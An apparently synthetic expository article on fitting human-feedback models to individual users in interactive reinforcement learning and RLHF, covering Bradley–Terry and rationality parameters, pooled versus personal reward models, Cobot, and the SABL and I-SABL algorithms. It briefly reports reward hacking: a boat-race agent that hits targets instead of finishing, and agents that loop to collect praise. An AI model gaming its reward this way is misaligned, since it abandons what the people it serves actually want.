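# Personal Human Models in Interactive Reinforcement Learning: Fitting Feedback Models to Individual Users, and the Data This Takes

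## What does a human model do in interactive reinforcement learning?

In interactive reinforcement learning, people train a computer program, called the agent, by giving feedback on what it does. The method grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, which is calculated by a formula called the reward function. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function has to include everything the designer wants from the agent, because the agent has no other information about its goal.

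For a small problem, a designer can write the reward formula in one line. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that loses a point for every step and gains one at the goal. In larger problems, the formula can lead to behavior the designer did not foresee. The same survey describes a boat race in which the agent hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because the targets gave more reward. For many everyday tasks, nobody knows how to write the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function.

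Interactive reinforcement learning uses people's ability to recognize a good result, such as a clean table, when they see it. Their feedback replaces the programmed reward or supplements it. The best-known form today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classes as a sub-field of interactive reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), language model developers now use RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. In that process, human feedback is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

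Christiano and colleagues' experiments are a simple example of how a human model is used. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A neural network learned from these picks to score behaviour, and the agent trained on the scores while the contractor kept answering. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour whose reward function would be hard to write by hand.

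The contractor in that procedure supplied picks, but the agent needs numbers. To convert picks into numbers, the system needs an assumption about how a person who wants certain things will answer. This assumption is the human model, a rule linking what a person wants to the feedback they give. The system works backwards through this rule to estimate the reward function from the feedback. The resulting estimate is called the reward model.

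### Reading different kinds of feedback

Four kinds of feedback matter most here. In a demonstration, a person shows the agent how to do the task, and in a correction, they change what it is doing, for example by pushing a robot's arm aside. A trainer gives reward or punishment while the agent acts. A rater chooses between two pieces of behaviour, or two answers from a language model. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call the first two kinds instructive, because they show the agent what to do, and the other two evaluative, because they indicate how well it is doing. Below, "user" means the person the system has to suit, who need not be the trainer or rater.

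None of these can go straight into the agent as reward. This is clearest for live reward and punishment, even though they already come as numbers. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The experimenters scripted every dog to take the same safe detour in the third and last round, and varied only the first two rounds. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. When the dog had previously walked straight through the green, they gave the first step of the detour 9.8 on average. They gave that step −18.3 when the dog had taken the same detour all along, and −10.8 when it had earlier taken the best route. Individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviations were above 20), but on average people praised the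 step when it improved on what they had seen and punished it when it did not.

An agent can interpret a −18 on the slider in at least three ways, and it can learn different behaviour from each. It could treat the number as reward to maximise, but earlier studies had found that this often leads agents into loops that repeatedly collect praise. TAMER, an older method, treats the number as a judgement of the action itself, regardless of what the agent has been doing lately. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, treats it as a judgement of how much better or worse the action is than what the agent would normally do under its current policy.

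*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single method for all such cases. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice and specifies which options the person was choosing among and which behaviour each option stands for.

| Feedback | Options open to the person | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
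| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping where the robot stands, or carrying on |
| Live reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | The robot's path, or the path the person expected |

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a rater compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal, the answer gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug gives information about both, because the person could also have stopped short of the goal and did not. They acknowledge that, for feedback other than comparisons, the system designer has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a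 wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

Recent papers still use this approach. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and descriptions, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

### The choice rule and its one parameter

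The recipe still lacks a rule for how good people are at choosing. If they always chose the best option, a single slip would rule out the true reward function altogether. The usual remedy is to suppose that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options exponentially more often. The chance of choosing option c is then

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r is the reward of the behaviour an option stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β is the rationality parameter. With two options, A and B, dividing top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) leaves

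P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

The same formula follows from a model of noisy perception that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, take from the economics of choice. In this model, a person perceives each option's reward with a random error and picks the option whose reward seems larger. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors follows the logistic distribution, and the chance of picking A is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Dividing every error by β multiplies the reward difference inside σ by β, so a larger β means smaller errors. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the chance of picking the better option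 approaches 1.

When the rewards of two answers differ by 1, a rater with β = 0.5 picks the better one 62% of the time, a rater with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Raters also make fewer errors when the difference in reward is larger. If the difference is 0.1, the rater with β = 3 picks the better answer only 57% of the time.

The learning system applies this rule in reverse, using the rater's choice to infer which option is better. Suppose the system thinks it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1, and the rater picks A. If the system assumes the rater's β is 3, it should be 95% sure that A is better. If it assumes β is 0.5, it should be only 62% sure, even though the rater gave the same answer. Six independent answers in a row for A from a rater with β = 0.5 carry as much weight as one from a rater with β = 3. The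 assumed β therefore matters, but in practice many systems assume a value without checking it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work typically either left β out of the formula, effectively setting it to 1, or fixed one value for every kind of feedback.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer does not change the percentages. β only multiplies these differences, so a rater with β = 3 who sees a difference of 1 gives the same percentages as a rater with β = 1 who sees a difference of 3.

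The rule is only roughly true of people. It implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one option is far better, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was a coin flip, which caps the chance of a correct answer at 95% however large the difference. Kaufmann and colleagues report a result by Skalse and Abate that offers some theoretical reassurance. In learning from demonstrations, a system that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any departure from that assumption, while one that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices tolerates quite a range of departures.

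### Two things that can differ between people

People can differ in two parts of the formula, r and β. Suppose three raters compare a short answer with a long one. The first prefers the short answer by 1 and has β = 3, so she picks it 95% of the time. The second has the same preference but β = 0.5, and picks it 62% of the time. The third is as reliable as the first, with β = 3, but prefers the long answer by 1 and picks the short one 5% of the time. A system should give the first two raters short answers, but it should trust each of the first rater's choices more.

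Researchers have personalised each place separately. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe one family of methods that keeps a common reward and gives each rater j their own reliability βⱼ, as in σ(βⱼ(r(A) − r(B))), and another that gives each rater, or each group of raters, their own reward function. With a common reward and positive values of β, all raters lean the same way on every pair and differ only in how strongly. Such a model can fit the first two raters above, but it can fit the third only by giving him a negative β, which would reverse all his preferences, including the ones he shares with everybody else.

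β also doesn't capture everything about how a person gives feedback. Liu and colleagues point out that one rater may be reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others, which a single number cannot express. Trainers also differ in when they stay silent, and their silence is hard to interpret. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. This may be because the agent has improved and there is less to say, or because the trainer is tired. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when it receives no feedback. That suits a trainer who falls silent when satisfied, but it loses information when a trainer uses silence to signal a mistake.

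A personal model is a human model or reward model in which at least one part (the reward, the reliability or the habits) is fitted to one individual. A shared model uses the same version of every part for everyone. In a position paper, Lindner and El-Assady argue that human models have to be personal because personality and prior knowledge affect how people give feedback. They ask which traits matter but do not measure them.

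### How standard training loses the rater

Most systems use a shared model, partly because of how they store the data. When developers train a language model with RLHF, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the records, which is the same as finding the reward function under which the raters' choices were most probable. Lambert's textbook gives this step in three lines of code, which take the chosen and rejected texts as inputs but not the rater's identity. The code also has no β, so a careful rater's choice counts as much as a careless one's.

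A model fitted to pooled ratings represents the average rater. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average. They imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A Bradley–Terry model that matches those pooled votes gives the two answers a reward difference of about 0.04, nearly a tie. It would give the same difference if every rater had been nearly indifferent. Nobody can therefore tell from the pooled votes whether the raters were split into two groups with firm preferences or had no strong view.

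Real agreement figures have the same ambiguity. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the screened raters who produced its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, this rate could come from raters who share one reward function and each pick the better answer 84% of the time, or from raters who never make mistakes but truly differ, with 84% preferring one answer and 16% the other on each pair.

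Kaufmann and colleagues list two ways to handle raters who disagree: learning each rater's preferences separately or learning the group's mean. They find the second more common. Learning the mean is simpler, but learning separate preferences does not require a new kind of data. Barreto and colleagues point out that each answer comes from a particular rater, so the rater can be identified when the answer is collected. Recording this takes one more column in the data set, with an anonymous number for each rater.

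## Why should one model not serve everyone?

If a data set records who gave each answer, developers can fit a model to each person. This takes more data and makes training harder, so it needs a justification. Lindner and El-Assady look for one in how people give feedback, and Barreto and colleagues in what people want.

In a 2022 position paper, Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of human feedback must be personal, contextual and dynamic. "Personal" means that no universal model can describe how people interact with a learning agent. "Contextual" means that feedback depends on the setting. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using an assistant on a phone. "Dynamic" means that people's knowledge, energy and motivation change as they work with the system.

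A personal model accounts for the user's personality and prior knowledge. A user's conscientiousness, for example, probably affects how they evaluate an agent. Prior knowledge affects what a person can judge and which kinds of feedback they can give reliably. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly. A novice may not be able to, but may still judge other people's attempts well if the interface is good.

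This leads them to ask which type of feedback a system should request from each user, how far it should trust that user's answers, and which explanations would help the user give better ones. The first two questions can be expressed in terms of the rationality parameter β. If the novice has a low β for demonstrations and a high β for comparisons, the system should ask for comparisons. If the system assumes the expert's β for both people, it will treat the novice's clumsy demonstration as evidence of what the novice wants.

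The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how much a system loses by using one model for everyone. The remark about conscientiousness is a conjecture. The paper also acknowledges that researchers use simple human models mainly because these keep learning tractable, and that more realistic ones will probably make reinforcement learning harder.

### Choosing before or after the user is known

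Barreto and colleagues' argument allows that loss to be calculated. They describe a game in which a system has two answers to a prompt, A and B, and must show one of them to a user drawn at random. Let z be the probability that this user prefers A. If the system has to choose before it knows who the user is, the best it can do is to show everyone the answer that is more popular on average. If it can choose afterwards, it can show each user the answer that this user is more likely to prefer. Writing E for the average over users, the second system does at least as well as the first:

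E[max(z, 1−z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1−E[z]).

For any user, the larger of z and 1−z is at least z and at least 1−z. Its average over users is therefore at least as large as both the average of z and the average of 1−z.

Suppose 60% of users prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer it with probability 0.2. The table shows how often each system pleases them and the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to each group.

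| Users | Chance of preferring A | Reward of A minus reward of B | Pleased if everyone gets A | Pleased by a personal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 90% | +2.20 | 90% | 90% (gets A) |
| Second group (40%) | 20% | −1.39 | 20% | 80% (gets B) |
| Everyone | 62% | +0.49, from pooled votes | 62% | 86% |

The shared choice, A, pleases 62% of users, and the personal choice pleases 86%. A system that doesn't know the user would please only 53% if it mixed the answers, showing A 62% of the time and B 38% of the time.

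The whole gain of 24 percentage points comes from the second group, because the first gets A either way. The size of this gain depends on how many users tend to disagree with the shared choice and how strongly. If the second group preferred A with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2, the gain would shrink to 4 points. If both groups preferred A, one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6, there would be no gain.

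That last case covers people who share a reward function and differ only in β, as long as every β is positive. The inequality therefore supports fitting personal reward functions, but it gives no direct reason to fit a personal β, which matters earlier, when the system is learning from people's answers.

### What pooling does to disagreement

A shared reward model fitted to votes from both groups would learn a gap of 0.49 in favour of A, just as if every user picked A 62% of the time. Under that model, the 38% of votes for B are random errors by people who slightly prefer A, although most of those votes came from users who clearly prefer B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth.

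The pooled gap is not even the average of the two groups' gaps, which is 0.76. The logistic function flattens out at both ends, so strong preferences add less to the vote than they do to the reward. This can reverse the result. If the second group preferred A with probability 0.01, its gap would be −4.60. The pooled votes would still favour A, by 54% to 46%, but the average gap would be −0.52, in favour of B. (This supposes that one person's reward can be compared with another's, and that a large gap reflects a strong preference and not just a high β.)

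*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person described by a pooled reward model a "mythical user" and studies how badly optimising for this user can serve real ones. It gives each user their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1. If each user supplies only one comparison, any method will fall well short of the best achievable average utility in some populations. At β = 5, the paper's formula implies that a method can achieve as little as 39% of that best average. This is a worst case, but the benchmark is the best single policy for everyone, so pooling comparisons can fall short even of what one shared model could achieve.

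With more than two answers, pooling also favours compromises. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data, which can give each answer its own reward, ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random user prefers the answer to another one drawn at random. Suppose 60% of users like a short answer best, then a medium one, then a long one, while 40% like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one. If each pair comes up equally often, the medium answer scores 0.7 and the short one 0.6. The shared model therefore ranks the medium answer first, although 60% of users prefer the short one. A personal model for each user could rank that user's favourite first.

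Disagreement of this kind is common in real data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two data sets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. Leaving out pairs on which raters had at most slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one data set and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and found that length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disputes in the first data set and 44% in the second. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from taste or unclear prompts, although the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

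The reward models Zhang and colleagues tested preferred one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, whereas a model that had learned the gap of 0.49 calculated above would at least be nearly neutral between A and B. This is partly because developers often keep only the majority's vote, which turns a 62–38 split into a plain win for A. But the same thing happened when the models learned from every rater's vote, probably because a real model is trained on only a few votes per pair and has to generalise from other pairs, so it need not reproduce the split on any one of them.

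### When a shared model is the better choice

If all users agree, both sides of the inequality are equal and a personal model gains nothing. Barreto and colleagues point out that the best model then ignores who the user is. A developer who also considers models that distinguish between users has more candidates to choose from. The error bound from Barreto and colleagues grows with the number of candidates, so the developer may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

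Most people, for example, want accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated users' tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. Accuracy, as scored by another language model, affected votes more than anything else measured. About 73% of the time, a user with average tastes would pick an answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over an otherwise similar one scored 3.

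The same estimates show a limit to the argument for personal models. About 16% of users appeared to put no weight on accuracy, though this figure depends partly on the form of the model and on how well the scoring worked. A system that maximised each user's approval would not favour correct answers for these users. The inequality covers only whether a user prefers an answer, not whether the system should give it.

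In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personal models but accepts this limit. She would personalise tone, length, format and the level of expertise an answer assumes, but keep factual accuracy and protection of third parties the same for everyone. Auditors could still check the shared part, which partly answers the objection that nobody could audit a system that behaves differently for each user.

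### The cost of finding out who the user is

The inequality compares a system that has no information about the user with one that has the exact value of z. Real systems fall in between. Suppose that a system in the two-group example predicts each user's group correctly with probability q, whichever group the user belongs to. It then pleases a fraction 0.14 + 0.72q of users. This exceeds the shared choice's 62% only if q is above two-thirds, so acting on less accurate predictions is worse than giving everyone the shared choice.

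A more careful system would use the group sizes as its first estimate of which group a user belongs to, then update that estimate with each answer. Suppose it first asks the user to choose between A and B. A user who picks B has an 84% chance of belonging to the second group, so the system should show B to that user next time. This one answer raises the share of users the system pleases from 62% to 76%, which is 60% of the possible gain.

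The example makes learning look easy because the system already knows that there are two groups, how large they are and what each prefers. The system also asks about the same pair it will have to choose between. Learning is slower when there are many tastes to learn and the prompts are new each time. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulations, 40 choices per user closed 58% of the gap between a system that knew only the average user's tastes and one that knew each user's exactly. The system learning from those choices also started with a good estimate of how tastes vary across the population.

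### Does context matter more than the person?

Someone who wants a short answer today may want a long one tomorrow. If most disagreement comes from such changes, a model of the person will learn little of use, and the system should adapt to each request instead.

Fradkin and colleagues compared the two kinds of information by simulating users with the tastes they had estimated. They had each system choose among ten language models, and calculated how often users would prefer the chosen model's answer to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

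| What the system knows | Chooses after seeing all ten answers | Chooses before any answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 53% | 50% |
| The user's tastes | Not tested | 55% |
| Both | 65% | 56% |

In both columns, adding the user's tastes to the prompt helped. Before any answer existed, knowing the user's tastes helped more than knowing the prompt, though partly because the researchers' methods were poor at predicting answers from prompts.

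Arena rarely shows which votes came from the same person, so, as Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes. Their simulations assume that all of the variation is lasting. If much of it comes from passing mood or circumstance, knowing the user is less valuable than the table suggests.

Gârbacea replies to this objection that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as how much detail someone wants, rightly depend on the situation. That is plausible, but she offers no measurements of either.

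Psychologists have measured how much people differ from one another and how much each person varies, though in behaviour other than feedback to a learning agent. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variation in daily experiences related to personality, but only 31% to 55% of the variation in behaviour. The rest was variation within the same person. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, reviews evidence that much of this within-person variation is itself personal, because people respond differently to the same changes in situation. He reports very large effects for several outcomes, including anxiety, leadership and task performance.

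A programmer might want short answers about code and long ones about medicine. A model that uses only the topic can't predict this, and neither can one that assigns each user a single preferred length. Barreto and colleagues' z can represent it because z is the probability that a particular user prefers response A for a particular prompt. Lindner and El-Assady's position paper left open whether researchers could model context and personality separately. In a 2023 summary of the paper, Lindner wrote that the two interact and that models have to cover them together.

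### Would a model for each group be enough?

In the two-group example, a system needs to know only which group a user belongs to. If real users fell into a few such groups, one model per group would provide most of the benefit of personal models with far less data from each person. The simplest version would group users by traits that developers can identify in advance, such as age, gender or education.

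Studies of how people rate texts for toxicity, politeness and similar qualities give little support to modelling people by demographic group. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed ten data sets of such ratings. The raters' recorded characteristics, mostly demographic, explained at most about 11% of the variation. Differences between the texts explained up to about 70%, and 25% to 70% remained unexplained. By contrast, recorded characteristics and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012, so groups can work well where opinion follows party lines. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that adding demographic groups to a model of individual raters' judgements of toxic content did not significantly improve its predictions.

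Group differences may still show up on particular texts. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four data sets of ratings of harmful language. In two of them, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect on its own, but some mattered in combination with the text. In one, hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. When the researchers split the raters in a third data set into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. Some of that mismatch may be statistical noise, but it suggests that people in the same demographic group still differ.

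A developer could instead group people who give similar answers. This requires several answers from each person and a record of who gave them. Gölz and colleagues note that nobody can sort users into groups when each gives a single unlabelled comparison.

Such groups work well only if tastes come in a few fixed combinations. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. This allows 8,192 kinds of user, far too many to model separately, but 13 numbers can describe any one of them.

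## How do trainers differ in the way they reward and punish, and can a learner infer it?

Cobot, a software agent in an online community, learned a separate set of preferences for each person who trained it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (*Cobot*, 2001) placed it in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chatted in shared rooms. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, quoting the sports pages, commenting on the mood of the room, starting a word game called a roll call, or saying nothing. Users could reward or punish it with a typed command. They could also hug or spank it, which counted as a weaker reward or punishment.

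The researchers gave each user a separate list of weights rather than fitting one set of preferences to the whole community. The weights linked features of the situation, such as how busy the room was or how many of the user's friends were there, to the nine actions. A positive weight made an action more likely when its feature was present. When several users were in the room, Cobot chose from a mixture of their individual policies.

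Cobot's designers expected people to want different things, and they did not want Cobot to have to discover this from scarce data. A single model that tracked which of some 250 users were present would also have learned more slowly. The designers correctly predicted that a few enthusiasts would do most of the training. Those users' tastes would have dominated a pooled model, but mixing separate models for each user limited how much any one person could influence Cobot.

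Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Most users gave little feedback: 218 gave 20 or fewer events, and only 15 gave 50 or more. One person, User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

Cobot learned to choose all nine actions about equally often for most users, so it had learned almost nothing about their preferences. For User M, it learned to pick a roll call 99% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. User S gave only 69 feedback events, but Cobot still learned to choose social commentary for this user 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A few preferences also depended on the setting. One user followed Cobot to its home room, where the two were usually alone, and seemed to want different behaviour from it there.

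The average reward Cobot received fell during the experiment, although it was learning what its most active trainers wanted. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users got bored with some actions, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their tastes. Cobot had a personal model of what each user wanted, but it interpreted everyone's feedback by the same rule, so it could not distinguish a satisfied user's silence from an indifferent user's.

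### Four training strategies

Many dog trainers give a treat for the right behaviour and nothing for the wrong one, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog did well. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) examines whether people who train software agents differ in the same way.

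Volunteers trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could press one key to reward the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing. The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions and to more than half of its wrong ones. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added sessions with paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

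| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

(The 2014 paper labels the volunteers' counts as participants, but they add up to 227, more than the 169 people who took part.)

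The two groups differ too much for either set of percentages to represent trainers in general. The researchers recruited many of the volunteers from dog-training communities, and in the first of two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers earned a bonus if their agent learned well, and the researchers left out sessions in which it learned less than half the task. Whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference.

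Most people kept to one strategy within a session. In the first volunteer study, trainers used the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced.

### How silence becomes evidence

To use these differences, a learner needs a rule for how each kind of trainer responds. In the model from Loftin and colleagues, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of silence is then

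P(silence, if the action was right) = (1−ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1−ε)μ⁻.

A trainer who mostly rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. She stays silent after 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14% of right actions and after 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 86% of wrong ones, so she is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one.

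Suppose the dog doesn't know which of the four directions is correct, so each has a 25% chance. It runs left and the trainer does nothing. The table shows the probability that left was correct for three kinds of trainer with the same ε.

| Trainer | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Chance that left was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) | 14% | 86% | 5% |
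| Balanced (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.1) | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Punishment-focused (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1) | 86% | 14% | 67% |

An explicit reward, by contrast, is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one for all three trainers, because the factor 1−μ⁺ appears in both probabilities and cancels. Likewise, a punishment is 19 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Only the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's strategy. Two silences from the reward-focused trainer are stronger evidence of a mistake than one punishment.

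The algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) applies this calculation after every action. For each point where a rat can appear, it starts by giving the four directions equal probabilities of being right. The dog runs in the direction with the highest probability. SABL then multiplies each direction's probability by the chance of the trainer's response if that direction were right, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

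SABL requires values for μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. If the designer sets them equal, the algorithm ignores silence, which is safe but discards information. If the designer mistakes a reward-focused trainer for a punishment-focused one, SABL treats the trainer's silence after each mistake as approval.

### Inferring the strategy

A second algorithm, I-SABL, infers the strategy during training. Suppose several rewards have shown the dog that it should run left when a rat comes from the left. It can then look back at every time a rat came from the left and compare how often the trainer was silent when the dog ran left and when it ran elsewhere. If most of the silences followed mistakes, the trainer is probably reward-focused, and the dog can apply this to rats from other directions, where it has had little explicit feedback.

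I-SABL does this in two alternating steps, starting from a random guess at the behaviour the trainer wants. It first calculates how well each possible combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the whole record of rewards, punishments and silences if that guess were correct. It then revises the guess. For each point where a rat can appear, it picks the direction with the highest score

score = a × (rewards − punishments) + w × silences,

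where the three counts cover the times the dog ran in that direction. The weight a is ln((1−ε)/ε). The weight w is the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances of silence, averaged over the combinations of μ⁺ and μ⁻ according to how well each fits the record. The algorithm repeats both steps until the guess stops changing. If it were certain that it had the reward-focused trainer from the table, a would be 2.94 and w would be −1.82, so each silence would count against a direction about 60% as much as a punishment.

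In the second volunteer study, the dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and in 23% with a version of SABL that assumed a balanced trainer. The same version had succeeded in 53% of sessions in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, who gave SABL less explicit feedback to learn from. Trainers began with a reward-focused strategy in 44% of sessions in the first study and 75% in the second. This fits their explanation, but only 26 people in the second study finished training at least one dog.

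The first study also compared SABL with two algorithms that treat feedback as numerical reward. One ignored silence and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. They learned the whole task in 17% and 19% of sessions, respectively.

With human trainers, the researchers measured how many actions the dog needed but not how much feedback the trainer gave. The feedback figures come from simulated trainers, who taught an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding certain obstacles. The table gives the averages up to the point where the agent identified the right combination of goal and obstacles from 192 possibilities.

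| Simulated trainer | Actions, SABL assuming balance | Actions, I-SABL | Rewards and punishments, SABL assuming balance | Rewards and punishments, I-SABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Reward-focused | 153 | 69 | 71 | 54 |
| Punishment-focused | 191 | 76 | 37 | 15 |

Inferring the strategy reduced the feedback needed by 60% with the punishment-focused trainer and by 24% with the reward-focused one, although the 24% is uncertain because the error margins overlap. With the balanced trainer, I-SABL did no worse for having to infer the strategy. A SABL agent that assumed the opposite of the trainer's real strategy failed to learn the task in most runs. The test favoured I-SABL somewhat, because the simulated trainers followed exactly the model it assumes.

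Real trainers depart from that model. One participant described tolerating mistakes at first because the dog was "new" to the task, and punishing them later. This trainer's early silence was neutral or mildly critical, while later silence probably meant approval. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the scripted dogs is also a problem for I-SABL, because people praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that it is sensible for trainers to praise a good action less once the agent has adopted it, because this saves effort. If a reward-focused trainer does this, an agent that has learned to treat their silence as criticism will start to count that silence as evidence against the actions it has learned best.

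### Trainers who are often wrong

The strategies above concern when people respond. Trainers also differ in how often their responses are correct, and SABL and I-SABL use one assumed error rate for everybody. Policy shaping, a method that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, puts this error rate at the centre. The trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and C, the trainer's consistency, is the probability that a label is correct. (C does for such labels roughly what β does for comparisons.) If an action is equally likely to be good or bad before any labels arrive, the chance that it is good afterwards is

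C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ),

where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones.

If an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones (Δ = 2) and C = 0.8, the chance that the action is good is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. With C = 0.6, it is 69%. With C = 0.2, it is only 6%, because the trainer is wrong four times out of five and so the extra "right" labels are evidence against the action. The agent multiplies this probability by the one it has learned from the task's own score and uses the result to choose its action. Feedback from a trainer with C near 0.5 therefore hardly affects its behaviour.

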